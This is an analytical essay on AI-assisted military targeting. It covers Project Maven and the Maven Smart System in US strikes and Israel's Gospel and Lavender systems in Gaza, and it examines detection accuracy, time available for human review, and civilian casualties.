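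According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg reported in 2024, Maven made correct identifications about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in poor conditions. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) lists several causes of trouble, including snow, dense foliage, decoys, and deserts where the weather quickly changes the landscape. The first models had at times scored below 10 per cent.

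All these numbers describe old models, and current ones are probably better. The figures officials have released since then mostly concern volume. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under a hundred to a thousand, and that adding language models had raised it to five thousand. These figures do not measure how many of the targets would be the right ones.

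A detector that is less accurate than an analyst can still be useful because it can search video that no analyst has time to watch, as Maven did in Syria in 2019.

### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance equipment was trained on the compound. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that Maven's software detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their friend Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. He told the American broadcaster NPR that the three had finished a day's work at an olive press and were driving home.

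The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, through Manson's book.

The software correctly detected a vehicle on the road, and an accuracy test would count that as a success. But the commander needed to know who was inside and whether they threatened the soldiers at the compound. A label could not provide that information, and nothing in the public account suggests that anyone else did. A human observer who noticed the vehicle would have faced the same question, and a commander in the middle of a raid had reason to fear reinforcements. Still, if nobody had noticed the vehicle, it might have driven past. When software finds more objects, people also have to make more decisions quickly and with little information.

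Maven's supporters argue that better detection saves civilians. Maven played no part in the American drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, but one team member wrote afterwards that the victims would have lived if resistance to the project had not delayed the use of AI on drone feeds. This argument is only partly convincing. The drone's operators had followed an aid worker's car for hours and mistaken ordinary errands for preparations for an attack, and software that labels cars and people would not have corrected that mistake. But the Air Force's review found that a child was visible in the footage two minutes before the launch, and a detector might have flagged the child. It is doubtful that such cases counted for much in the early design. A review of Manson's book in Inside Story concludes that the team mainly wanted to save soldiers' lives and seems to have paid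 little attention to civilian casualties.

### Google leaves and Palantir arrives

Google signed a contract in September 2017 to supply AI tools for analysing drone footage. When employees found out, they wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war". More than 4,600 signed a petition against the contract and at least 13 resigned, according to Firstpost. Google insisted that its technology was for "non-offensive uses only", Global News reported. On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the contract would lapse in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

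The employees had understood the project better than the company's statement suggested. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson explains that Cukor wanted Google to build a kind of Google Earth for war. A white dot would mark each object on a digital map, and a user could click on it, take its coordinates and target it. The same algorithm could help an analyst count trucks or an officer choose which truck to bomb, so Google could truthfully describe what its code did without being able to promise how the Pentagon would use it.

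Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until its Maven contract ended. Another company then maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped the work. Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons but dropped that commitment less than seven years later. Fortune (2026) reported that Google had agreed that year to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", although close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal.

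Cukor took the idea for the map to Palantir, a data-analysis company whose software had helped Marines in Afghanistan track roadside bombs. Manson's reporting shows that Palantir was developing a prototype from 2018, in competition with others, although *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) dates the company's arrival to 2024. The prototype became the Maven Smart System, which combines detections with other intelligence on one screen.

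This made it harder for operators to stop using the system. In Somalia, they could unplug the detector and carry on as before. An officer who gets all their maps, intelligence and target lists through one platform can still reject a particular recommendation, but can hardly do the job without it.

### Twenty people in place of two thousand

In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, based at Fort Bragg in North Carolina, began testing the Maven Smart System for targeting in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In the best-known result, a cell of about 20 people matched the work of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to Airwars, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), said the small team had outperformed the larger one.

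The comparison measures output per person in the cell, leaving out the people elsewhere who label the data, maintain the algorithms and supply the imagery. It also compares performance in an exercise with performance in a war. Some of the 2,000 presumably copied coordinates and passed messages between incompatible systems, work that can be cut without loss. But the comparison does not include how many targets each cell got wrong, or how much civilian harm each foresaw or missed.

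The staffing figures also bear on whether people have enough time to consider each target. Suppose each cell handled 1,000 targets in a ten-hour shift. The larger cell would have 20 hours of staff time per target, and the smaller would have 12 minutes. The target count and shift length are invented, but the larger cell would have a hundred times as much staff time per target whenever the two cells work at the same rate. Whether 12 minutes is enough depends on whether the software has replaced only the searching and typing or the checking as well.

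Military leaders answer such worries by promising to always keep a human in the loop. Manson told Hendrix that the Pentagon's policy does not require this, and that its formula of "appropriate" human judgment could mean supervision. In 2023 and 2024, the people developing the Maven Smart System showed Manson a decision cycle in which humans took part at six points. Computers were replacing people at three of them, and at one the human role was becoming supervisory. A person still made the final decision to strike, so the promise remained true even as the human role shrank. One officer used the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in rapid succession.

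The corps used the system to support Ukraine after Russia invaded in February 2022. The algorithms at first performed poorly with snow and tanks, and engineers retrained them overnight on new satellite images. By May the Americans were regularly sending Ukrainian forces "points of interest", each with a location and a time. They sent 70 on some days and 267 on one day. They avoided the word "target" so as not to appear to be fighting Russia themselves. The wording also left Ukrainian officers formally responsible for decisions about objects that American software and analysts had found, sometimes only seconds earlier. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the corps, later agreed that Maven was a weapons system.

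### Divided responsibility and the strikes of 2024

The Pentagon split the project in 2022. The NGA absorbed much of the core work, including computer vision, and other parts were to go to the new Chief Digital and AI Office. That second transfer stalled because Congress had not passed a full budget, according to *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest, 2022). There are ordinary administrative reasons for such a division, but it meant that one agency looked after the detection algorithms, another office took over other parts of the programme, Palantir built the platform and the combatant commands used it in strikes. When work is divided this way, the people responsible for using a system can easily be different from the people who understand it.

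On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. Later that month, Schuyler Moore, Centcom's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. Moore said the algorithms had also helped find rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea, and that a person checked the result of every step that involved AI.

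One of the February strikes hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent the family a letter of condolence. When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed, a Centcom spokesperson replied that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then added that Centcom had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

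The second answer undermines the first, since an investigation that cannot establish whether software was involved will not find signs of it. It also weakens an argument Maven's supporters made to Manson, that the system would improve accountability because it tags every piece of data. The tags may exist, but Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments and found none that examined the technology behind the choice of target. The strike may have involved no AI, or a detection may have been correct and the harm caused by the choice of weapon or timing. Without a record, nobody outside the military can tell these cases apart, and Centcom's answer suggests that its own investigators could not either.

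### Did civilian deaths in Somalia rise because of Maven?

In November 2026 Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm, and The Intercept published the first attempt to measure Maven's effect on civilians. Shabibi used Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in Somalia to compare the two years before the software arrived in December 2017 with the two years after. The figures are from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), and the last row is deaths divided by strikes.

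| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths comes from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher rate per strike, but the evidence for that increase is weak. One in seven of the 64 earlier strikes is about nine, and one in five of the 153 later strikes is about 31. With so few strikes, a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

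Software meant to find more targets faster would be expected to increase strikes, but so would the new rules. In March 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike there required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened that standard and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. These changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm per strike without any AI. They covered the entire later period but only about nine months of the earlier one, so the comparison cannot separate their effects from Maven's. Comparing those nine months with the months just after December 2017 would be a fairer test, though it would involve even fewer strikes.

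Comparing strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived is also difficult because operators disconnected the software soon afterwards. The "after" period must therefore include strikes in which it played no part. The organisation keeping the records also changed, since the Bureau of Investigative Journalism gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, according to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*.

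The military's own figures are no better a basis for comparison. The Intercept (2020) reported that by early 2020 US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of operations in Somalia, a woman and a child killed in an April 2018 strike. By then, Amnesty International had found credible evidence of 14 civilian deaths in just five strikes, according to The Nation's *Death From Above*.

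Shabibi acknowledges the looser rules and does not claim that Maven caused the increase. She concludes more narrowly, and fairly, that there is no evidence the software reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but Bot Mutiny's account of the reply includes no data. A proper test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, under the same rules. But the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Centcom says it does not know whether the strike in al-Rawi's case did.

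## The Maven Smart System: what the operator sees and what is left out

Public knowledge of the Maven Smart System's screens comes mainly from Palantir's documents, journalists' interviews and a ten-minute demonstration in March 2026 by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Palantir hosted the event, so the audience presumably saw the system at its best. These sources still give enough detail to follow a target from one screen to the next and see where information can be lost.

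### The map and the board

Operators mostly use two views. The first is a map that combines drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly units. At Centcom it drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and draws on more now, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Computer-vision models search the images and put a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts can confirm or correct the labels. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones such as schools and hospitals.

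The second view is a board with a column for each stage of the targeting process. Each target is a card that staff move from column to column. Palantir's product description, *Target Workbench* (2023), says users can attach photographs and documents to a target, set the approvals it needs and see a log of changes to it. The software can also warn them about the "decay time" of intelligence, meaning how soon it goes out of date, and draw on the no-strike list.

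Stanley's demonstration joined the two views. According to the transcript in Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, Stanley moved a detected vehicle onto the board with "left click, right click, left click". The software then ranked the units that could strike it by weapon match, time to target, fuel and munitions. The best match could reach the vehicle in 4 minutes and 23 seconds. A user who accepts a match can order the strike and watch the result without leaving the system. Stanley said the same work used to take hours and involve eight or nine separate systems. Maven can also send orders straight to a weapon system. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* recounts a 2020 test in which it sent fire orders to an Army rocket launcher.

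### What language models add

The platform gained large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, after Palantir agreed in late 2024 to bring Anthropic's Claude onto classified networks. (Anthropic and the Pentagon have since fallen out over the terms.) Manson told Bateman that these models speed up the steps between a detection and a decision, but do not find the objects in the images. CSIS describes tools that let users ask questions about documents they have uploaded and build assistants for particular tasks. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that language models can also look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action.

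*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that a commander can request a list of one kind of target, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can go through the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

These functions are harder to check than a yellow box. A reviewer can look at the picture to check whether a detector has mistaken a tractor for a tank. But to find out whether a summary of forty reports left out the one that disagrees, the reviewer has to read the reports, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

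### Users and money

*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Much of the growth came during Operation Epic Fury, the American air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February. From 1 October the Marine Corps offered accounts to authorised personnel at every level of the commands it covers, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026). Many account holders never handle a target, since the system now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). The number of users therefore does not show how many people review strikes.

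In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the system a programme of record, a formally approved programme with its own place in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year in September. He promised "stable funding" in a memo, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and a related network for coordinating fires. Palantir's contract has a ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion through 2029.

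### One target, from photograph to order

An abstraction layer is a step in software that replaces detailed data with something simpler, such as a label, a score or an icon. Stanley used the term approvingly for the whole Maven Smart System. Nobody could use 179 feeds without such layers, but each layer also removes information that a later reviewer might need.

In this invented example, a well-drilling company keeps a rig in a walled yard at the edge of a town. The rig is a lorry with a long steel mast folded along its back, and from above it looks like a missile launcher. Two months ago an analyst wrote in a file that the yard probably belonged to a driller. A watchman lives with his family in a hut by the gate. At dawn a satellite photographs the yard. The steps that follow are those in the public descriptions.

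The photograph first joins the other feeds on the map. An analyst can compare it with radar and intercepted signals on one screen, whereas some analysts previously worked from printouts collected at different terminals. The way such maps work suggests that the age of each item can be lost at this step, because the dawn photograph, a ten-minute-old signal and a years-old description of a building all appear in what Palantir's documentation calls a "live, synchronized view". Palantir evidently recognised the danger, since it built in the decay-time warnings, but Centcom has not said publicly whether or how it uses them.

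A detector then puts a yellow box around the rig. This helps a great deal because there is so much imagery. A satellite company's technology chief told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. But the box alone doesn't show how confident the detector is. If the threshold for showing a box is a score of 0.70, a rig that scores 0.71 gets the same box as a real launcher that scores 0.99, unless the screen also displays the score. The public descriptions mention boxes and labels but no scores, so this loss is also an inference. The Pentagon's accuracy figures from 2024 do document detection errors.

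The box is labelled "launcher", which lets staff sort thousands of detections and search for one type, but the label leaves out the alternatives. A classifier typically scores several types of object and reports the highest, so "drilling rig" may have come a close second. If the engineers never trained the classifier on drilling rigs, that label would have received no score. It is not known whether Maven's screen shows the runner-up. An analyst who checks the label sees a long tube on a lorry, which could also be a drilling rig, and confirms the label.

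Three clicks turn the detection into a target record, which holds the photograph, location, approvals and log in one place. Staff previously copied these between systems. Users see only the stages of the process that their role allows, which Palantir advertises as a security feature. An imagery analyst, for example, might see the columns "In Investigation" and "Sent for Approval" but nothing after them. There are good reasons to restrict secret information, and Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of how the Army developed the system, points out that the same feature lets allies use Maven. But an analyst with doubts about the yard might not see that the target had moved on towards a strike.

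The old note about the driller can also be lost at this point, though this is an inference. Users can attach documents to a record, but someone has to know that the note exists and think it worth attaching. A record without it does not look incomplete. In an essay excerpted by Longreads (2026), Kevin T. Baker argues that plans always look complete afterwards because of what people filtered out while making them.

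Next the target joins a ranked list, which directs attention to the enemy's most important equipment first. A missile launcher would rank high. Because the list is sorted by importance and not reliability, it can place a doubtful launcher identification above a confirmed supply depot. The list also treats the yard as a target already, which changes the question from whether it is one to when to strike it. The same assumption appears in Palantir's document, in an example of what users want to know: "Of things that are targets, the priority of those things?" The effect of this wording on reviewers is an inference.

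The software then proposes a course of action. Matching a unit to a target means checking who is near, how much fuel they have and what they carry, and a computer does this faster and more reliably than a person. The ranking criteria in Stanley's demonstration all concerned whether a unit could carry out the strike efficiently. None concerned the people nearby, so the watchman's family would not have affected which option came first. The platform can produce collateral damage estimates separately, according to RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, and the ranking criteria are configurable, so a force could add expected civilian harm to them. The list in the demonstration also contained only ways to strike. It did not include watching the yard for another day, sending a drone for a closer look or leaving the target alone. Operators may have other ways to request these, but they would have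 to think of them without a prompt.

Finally, the commander approves and the order goes out. Sending it digitally means nobody has to retype coordinates, a step at which mistakes have killed people. The aircrew may receive very little of the information behind the order. In *Special Report*, an article for the defence publisher Janes, Rozouvan describes an example from a Palantir representative in which the platform sends a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer and the pilot need only confirm by releasing the missile. There is no public information on how much of the underlying evidence a pilot can call up in practice.

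An error can even affect later targeting. Stanley's demonstration ended with an assessment that the target was more than 95 per cent destroyed, with no collateral damage. An assessment from the air can miss civilian harm, so after a mistaken strike the record might show a destroyed launcher and nobody hurt. If such reports are used to build the next target list, as Klare describes, that list would be based on the false premise that the enemy kept launchers in yards like this one.

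### What each person has approved

Several people would have reviewed the strike on the drilling yard, and each might have done the job correctly. The analyst confirmed that the object looked like a launcher. The targeting officer confirmed that the record contained what the procedure required. The lawyer confirmed that a launcher in a yard away from any no-strike site was a lawful target. The commander chose a suitable aircraft, and the pilot confirmed the coordinates. Each approval was sound if the one before it was, but nobody had checked whether the yard contained a launcher.

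Adding reviewers does little to fix this. Suppose three reviewers examine the yard independently, and each would notice the mistake half the time. All three would miss it only one time in eight (½ × ½ × ½). But if they all read the same record, and the record omits the driller, they will probably all miss the mistake. A long chain of signatures can therefore provide much less protection than its length suggests. To benefit from several reviewers, a force has to give at least one of them a way to examine the evidence without relying on the record.

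Responsibility also becomes harder to assign as a target moves along the chain. An investigator could use Palantir's log to find out who moved the card and who approved it, which is a real improvement on whiteboards and telephone calls. But the product description presents it as a log of changes to the target and does not mention a record of which photographs or notes each reviewer opened. Without that record, an investigator cannot easily tell who examined the evidence and who clicked without examining it. RUSI's researchers insist that commanders and analysts must answer for mistakes however much of the process is automated, but in the drilling-yard case each of them could truthfully say that their own step was correct.

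The same problem exists higher up. In November 2026 Pentagon spokespersons declined to confirm who was in charge of the Maven Smart System programme, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. A source told her that the last known director had left the post. The office that runs the programme, recently renamed the Super Intelligence Office, had removed most of its officials' names from its website. The test of traceable responsibility is harder to meet for Congress and the public when the Pentagon will not confirm who is in charge, even though people inside the military may well know.

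### How long a thousand targets leaves for each

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a single person reviewing 1,000 targets one after another would have 86 seconds for each. Twenty people working in parallel, each on different targets, would have about 29 minutes for each. The same division works for other rates that officials have reported or hoped for:

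| Rate | One reviewer | Twenty in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 13,000 targets in 38 days, the average in Iran | 4 min 13 s | 84 min |
| 1,000 targets in a day, the first day in Iran | 86 s | 29 min |
| 5,000 targets in a day, an official's estimate of what language models allow | 17 s | 5 min 46 s |
| 1,000 decisions in an hour, an Army goal | 3.6 s | 72 s |

These figures are generous in assuming that all twenty seats are occupied day and night, which would take sixty people working eight-hour shifts. The Army's goal, which Probasco reports, covers decisions to dismiss targets as well as to choose them, and a dismissal may take only a moment. The goal also applies to firing units in general, so more than twenty people might share the work.

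Adding reviewers helps only at stages where people can divide the work. If twenty analysts and five lawyers send everything to one commander, the commander still has only 86 seconds per target, even working without sleep, as in the first column. Commanders deal with this by delegating approvals or approving targets in groups. Both are normal in a large campaign, but approving in groups means less thought goes into the final decision on each target.

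The calculation's bigger weakness is that it counts only work done on the day of the strike. The United States chose when to start this war, so its staff had probably vetted many of the first day's targets weeks or months earlier. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 came from prepared files and needed only a five-minute check for changes. Those checks would take 75 hours of staff time. Twenty reviewers have a combined 480 hours in a day, which leaves 405 hours for the 100 new targets, or about four hours each. The same total of 1,000 could therefore involve careful review or almost none, depending on the mix of old and new targets.

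Nobody outside the military knows how many targets came from prepared files and how many were moving or newly found. Manson told Bateman that many targets in Iran were probably of the second kind, and later days would have depended more on these as the prepared files ran out. Prepared files can also go out of date, so even after months of careful study, someone has to check on the day what a building is now. An out-of-date description appears to have led to the American strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the war. A reviewer can notice a change in five minutes if the screen shows a recent image beside an old one, with both dates, but five minutes may not be enough if the reviewer first has to find out that the image is old.

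### Does speed leave more room for judgment or less?

The people who built and use the system argue that it removes drudgery. Cukor said in March 2026 that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it. Probasco, whose team interviewed users and watched an exercise, describes the manual process as full of inefficiencies and chances for error. Manson told Hendrix about a 2001 strike in Afghanistan in which a targeting device ran out of power and reset to its own position when it came back on. The missile hit the American operators who had called it in. The fair comparison for the Maven Smart System is manual targeting as it was practised, in which officers sometimes lacked facts or made mistakes.

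Its defenders also make a good argument that it can help protect civilians. The commander sees a hospital marked in blue on the same map as the target while choosing a weapon, so no one has to remember to check a no-strike list in a separate database. A planner can also call up a recent image quickly, which may make feasible a check that would once have taken too long. Because the law requires commanders to take feasible precautions, better software should raise the standard of checking they have to meet.

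Speed has military value. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles and drove away before American aircraft could find the launchers. Faster strikes on Iran also gave its forces less chance to recover. According to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, Brigadier General John Cogbill of Centcom has called shortening kill chains, the steps from detecting something to destroying it, "universally good". Arranging strikes faster can also give a commander more time to decide. If a launcher will leave in an hour and the strike takes 50 minutes to arrange, the commander has ten minutes to decide. Software that cuts the arrangements to five minutes would increase that to 55 minutes.

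Officials add that people still make the decisions. In Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), Matthew Fecteau, an Army lieutenant colonel who works with AI, argues that analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review it and commanders make the final decision, while the software only sorts and ranks. Army doctrine gives commanders the final approval and makes them responsible for the level of risk they accept. According to the Kentucky National Guard, a Guard artillery unit that used Maven at the American air base in Qatar also reported that Maven speeds up the analyst's job without replacing it.

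Critics reply that a person can decide in this sense while approving whatever the machine recommends. Klare reports that Nilza Amaral of the London think tank Chatham House fears approval could become "a mere formality" because people rely on the machine's output. The artillery targeter whose "accept, accept, accept" Manson recorded had been sceptical at first, according to GZERO Media (2026), and could see little of why the machine had flagged each target. RUSI's researchers say that the degree of human oversight in Iran remains unclear. That is the right conclusion on the public evidence, because one targeter's habit does not establish how a whole command works, and a high approval rate would be consistent with either lazy reviewers or good recommendations.

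Cukor's figures allow an estimate of when the time saved leads to more judgment about each target. Suppose the software removed all of the data gathering, so that staff spent their whole day on analysis instead of 3 per cent of it. With the same staff and the same number of targets, each target would get about 33 times as much analysis as before. If the force struck ten times as many targets, each would still get about three times as much. At fifty times as many, each would get only two-thirds as much. Cutting the staff from 2,000 to 20, as in the Army's exercise, would reduce analysis per target to one-third of the old level even with no extra targets. The 97 per cent figure is a rough remark by the project's founder, and no software removes all the clerical work, so the real break-even point is probably lower than 33 times as many targets per staff member. A force can use this software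 to think harder about each target, but only if it does not use all the savings to strike more targets or employ fewer people.

The incentives have favoured quantity. Probasco reports that General Michael Kurilla judged the developers by the efficiency of targeting. Stanley asks nine questions before adopting an AI tool, including which part of the process it will speed up, how much it will reduce human input, and how to measure success. Success could mean fewer mistaken strikes, but in public Stanley and other officials cite numbers of targets and hours saved.

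Fecteau shares some of the critics' concern. He warns that reviewers may increasingly validate the model's logic instead of challenging it, and that they are more likely to agree with a recommendation that seems statistically certain. The software presumably still lets a reviewer stop a target on the board by clicking "reject", but whether an officer who rejects a fifth of the list is thanked or pressed to work faster depends on the command.

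A military can also adjust the number of human steps. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's British defence business, told Janes that the platform can adapt to how far a military "wants to automate targeting", within the law. Palantir's 2023 document lists the approvals a target needs among the settings a force can configure. When officials say that people decide, they are describing how American commanders currently choose to use the system. Another military, or the American one under more pressure, could keep the map and the board and remove most of the approvals.

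## Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems in Gaza

Intelligence officers have told reporters how they reviewed targets during Israel's war in Gaza, but the Israeli military has disclosed little about its software. By contrast, public sources describe the Maven Smart System's screens in some detail but give little idea of how long anyone looks at them.

The war began after Hamas-led fighters attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, killing around 1,200 people and abducting about 240. Most of what outsiders know about target review in the following weeks comes from two investigations by the Israeli online publication +972 Magazine and its sister site Local Call. The first, published in November 2023, drew on interviews with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. The second, published in April 2024, drew on interviews with six intelligence officers who had served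 in the war and worked with AI-generated targets. All spoke anonymously, and the Israeli military rejects their central claims.

### Three tools

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, picks out buildings and other objects. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* describes it as generating targets almost automatically. According to Common Dreams, a source said the army had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the software could produce 100 in a day.

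According to Abraham (2024), Lavender rated people by how likely they were to be militants. The army trained it on data about known members of the armed wings of Hamas and a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software learned which features these people shared and searched for the same features among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gives examples of features such a system could use, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. Lavender gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100, and anyone who scored above a chosen threshold became a potential target.

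Officers entered the names of people already marked as suspects into "Where's Daddy?", which tracked them and sent an alert when one of them entered the family home. An officer then marked the house for bombing.

Other reporting suggests the two systems were less clearly divided. According to The Jerusalem Post, three people familiar with the systems told the Washington Post that Lavender's scores and other estimates fed into the Gospel, an umbrella system that analysts could query. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) describes both tools in more modest terms.

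| Tool | Officers' account | Israeli military's account |
|---|---|---|
| The Gospel | Generates building targets almost automatically | Suggests objects for an analyst to examine |
| Lavender | Scores people and marks those above a threshold | A database that cross-references existing intelligence |
| Where's Daddy? | Alerts officers when a marked person is at home | Not mentioned in its published statements |

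### What the officers described

In earlier wars, a "human target" was a senior operative whom the army could kill at home even with civilians around. To approve one, an officer had to gather evidence of the person's rank, find their address and establish when they were home. After 7 October, the officers told Abraham, the army made every member of Hamas's armed wing a human target. A senior officer, B., said Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. The army therefore lacked the tens of thousands of names that the new policy required, and it used Lavender to produce them.

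About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked. They judged that it had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining why it had marked someone or looking at the raw intelligence. Four of the six sources said Lavender had marked some 37,000 people, most of them junior.

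B. spent about 20 seconds on each junior target and reviewed dozens a day. He checked only that the person was male, which he could do by voice. The armed wings have no women, so a woman's voice meant the machine had probably made a mistake. B. said he had "zero added value as a human" beyond stamping his approval.

A strike still depended on the expected harm to civilians. One source said the army allowed up to 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative in the first weeks, and another said up to 15. B. recalled that the limit later dropped to five and then rose again. The army approved far more for senior commanders. According to +972 Magazine, one source said the army had authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, who led Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade. *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, a later +972 Magazine investigation that drew on interviews with 15 intelligence officers,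 also found "triple-digit" authorisations for senior commanders.

Some officers defended the method. One said that in war there was no time to build a case against every junior militant, so the army had to accept a margin of error. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His worry about human reviewers is reasonable, since he said everyone in his unit had lost someone. But the army's sample measured only how often the software was right, and nothing in the testimony suggests that anyone compared its accuracy with that of careful human review.

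### What 20 seconds and 37,000 names imply

Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, so twenty officers could finish the list in a little over ten hours. At five minutes each, it would take about 3,080 hours, which fifty officers could complete in eight working days.

B.'s workload also suggests that he had time for longer checks. If "dozens" meant 60 targets a day, his checks took 20 minutes in total. He presumably had other duties, and a marked person might not stay at home for long. But B. said that superiors shouted at his unit for more targets, which means that much of the time pressure came from the army itself.

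Even a long check would have achieved little if the officer asked only about the target's sex, because it could catch only women marked by mistake. B. said the most common error arose when a Hamas operative gave his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger, and the army then bombed that person's home. The check would miss this error because the voice on the phone would still be male. In the terms of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the check did not track the fact that mattered, because its result would be the same for a fighter and for his brother.

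The testimony does not support taking 10 per cent of 37,000 and concluding that the army wrongly killed 3,700 people. The 37,000 were people marked at the system's peak, and no source gives the number attacked. The error rate came from one sample, while officers changed the threshold from day to day. The staff who checked the sample presumably relied on much of the same intelligence as the software, so they may have repeated some of its mistakes. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a person could be affiliated with it without belonging to its armed wing.

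The error rate also excludes everyone else in the house. An officer called A. gave the example of one operative at home with ten civilians, usually women and children. Even if Lavender identified the operative correctly, most of the dead would be civilians. Whether their deaths were unlawful depends on proportionality and precautions, which the error rate does not measure. The number of wrongful deaths could therefore be well below 3,700 or well above it.

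### The Israeli military's reply

In April 2024 the IDF told The Guardian that some of the claims were baseless and others reflected a flawed understanding of its directives and of international law. The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) contains the full reply. The IDF said Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It also denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one.

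A longer statement, first published in June 2024 and updated in October 2026, sets out the procedure. A tool suggests where an analyst should look. The analyst examines the basis of the suggestion, consults other sources where relevant and decides whether the person or object meets the legal definition of a target. An authorised intelligence officer must approve that finding. Other professionals then contribute, and an operational commander, who is not the analyst, decides whether to strike. The IDF says its procedures require an assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for each strike and do not permit strikes by category.

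The military also argues that the tools protect civilians. It says Hamas has tens of thousands of fighters and hides its people and equipment among civilians, so analysts have to sort through huge amounts of intelligence and can make mistakes if they miss a relevant item. According to the NZ Herald, the military told the Washington Post that the tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage". The officers Abraham interviewed supported part of this account, saying that Hamas's tunnels ran under hospitals and schools and that its fighters travelled in ambulances.

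### How well the evidence supports each account

Much of the military's reply is about what its orders require, while the officers describe what they did. Both could be accurate, since a unit under pressure may skip a required check. But the accounts conflict on whether Lavender rates people and whether the army allowed officers to adopt the system's results without an independent check.

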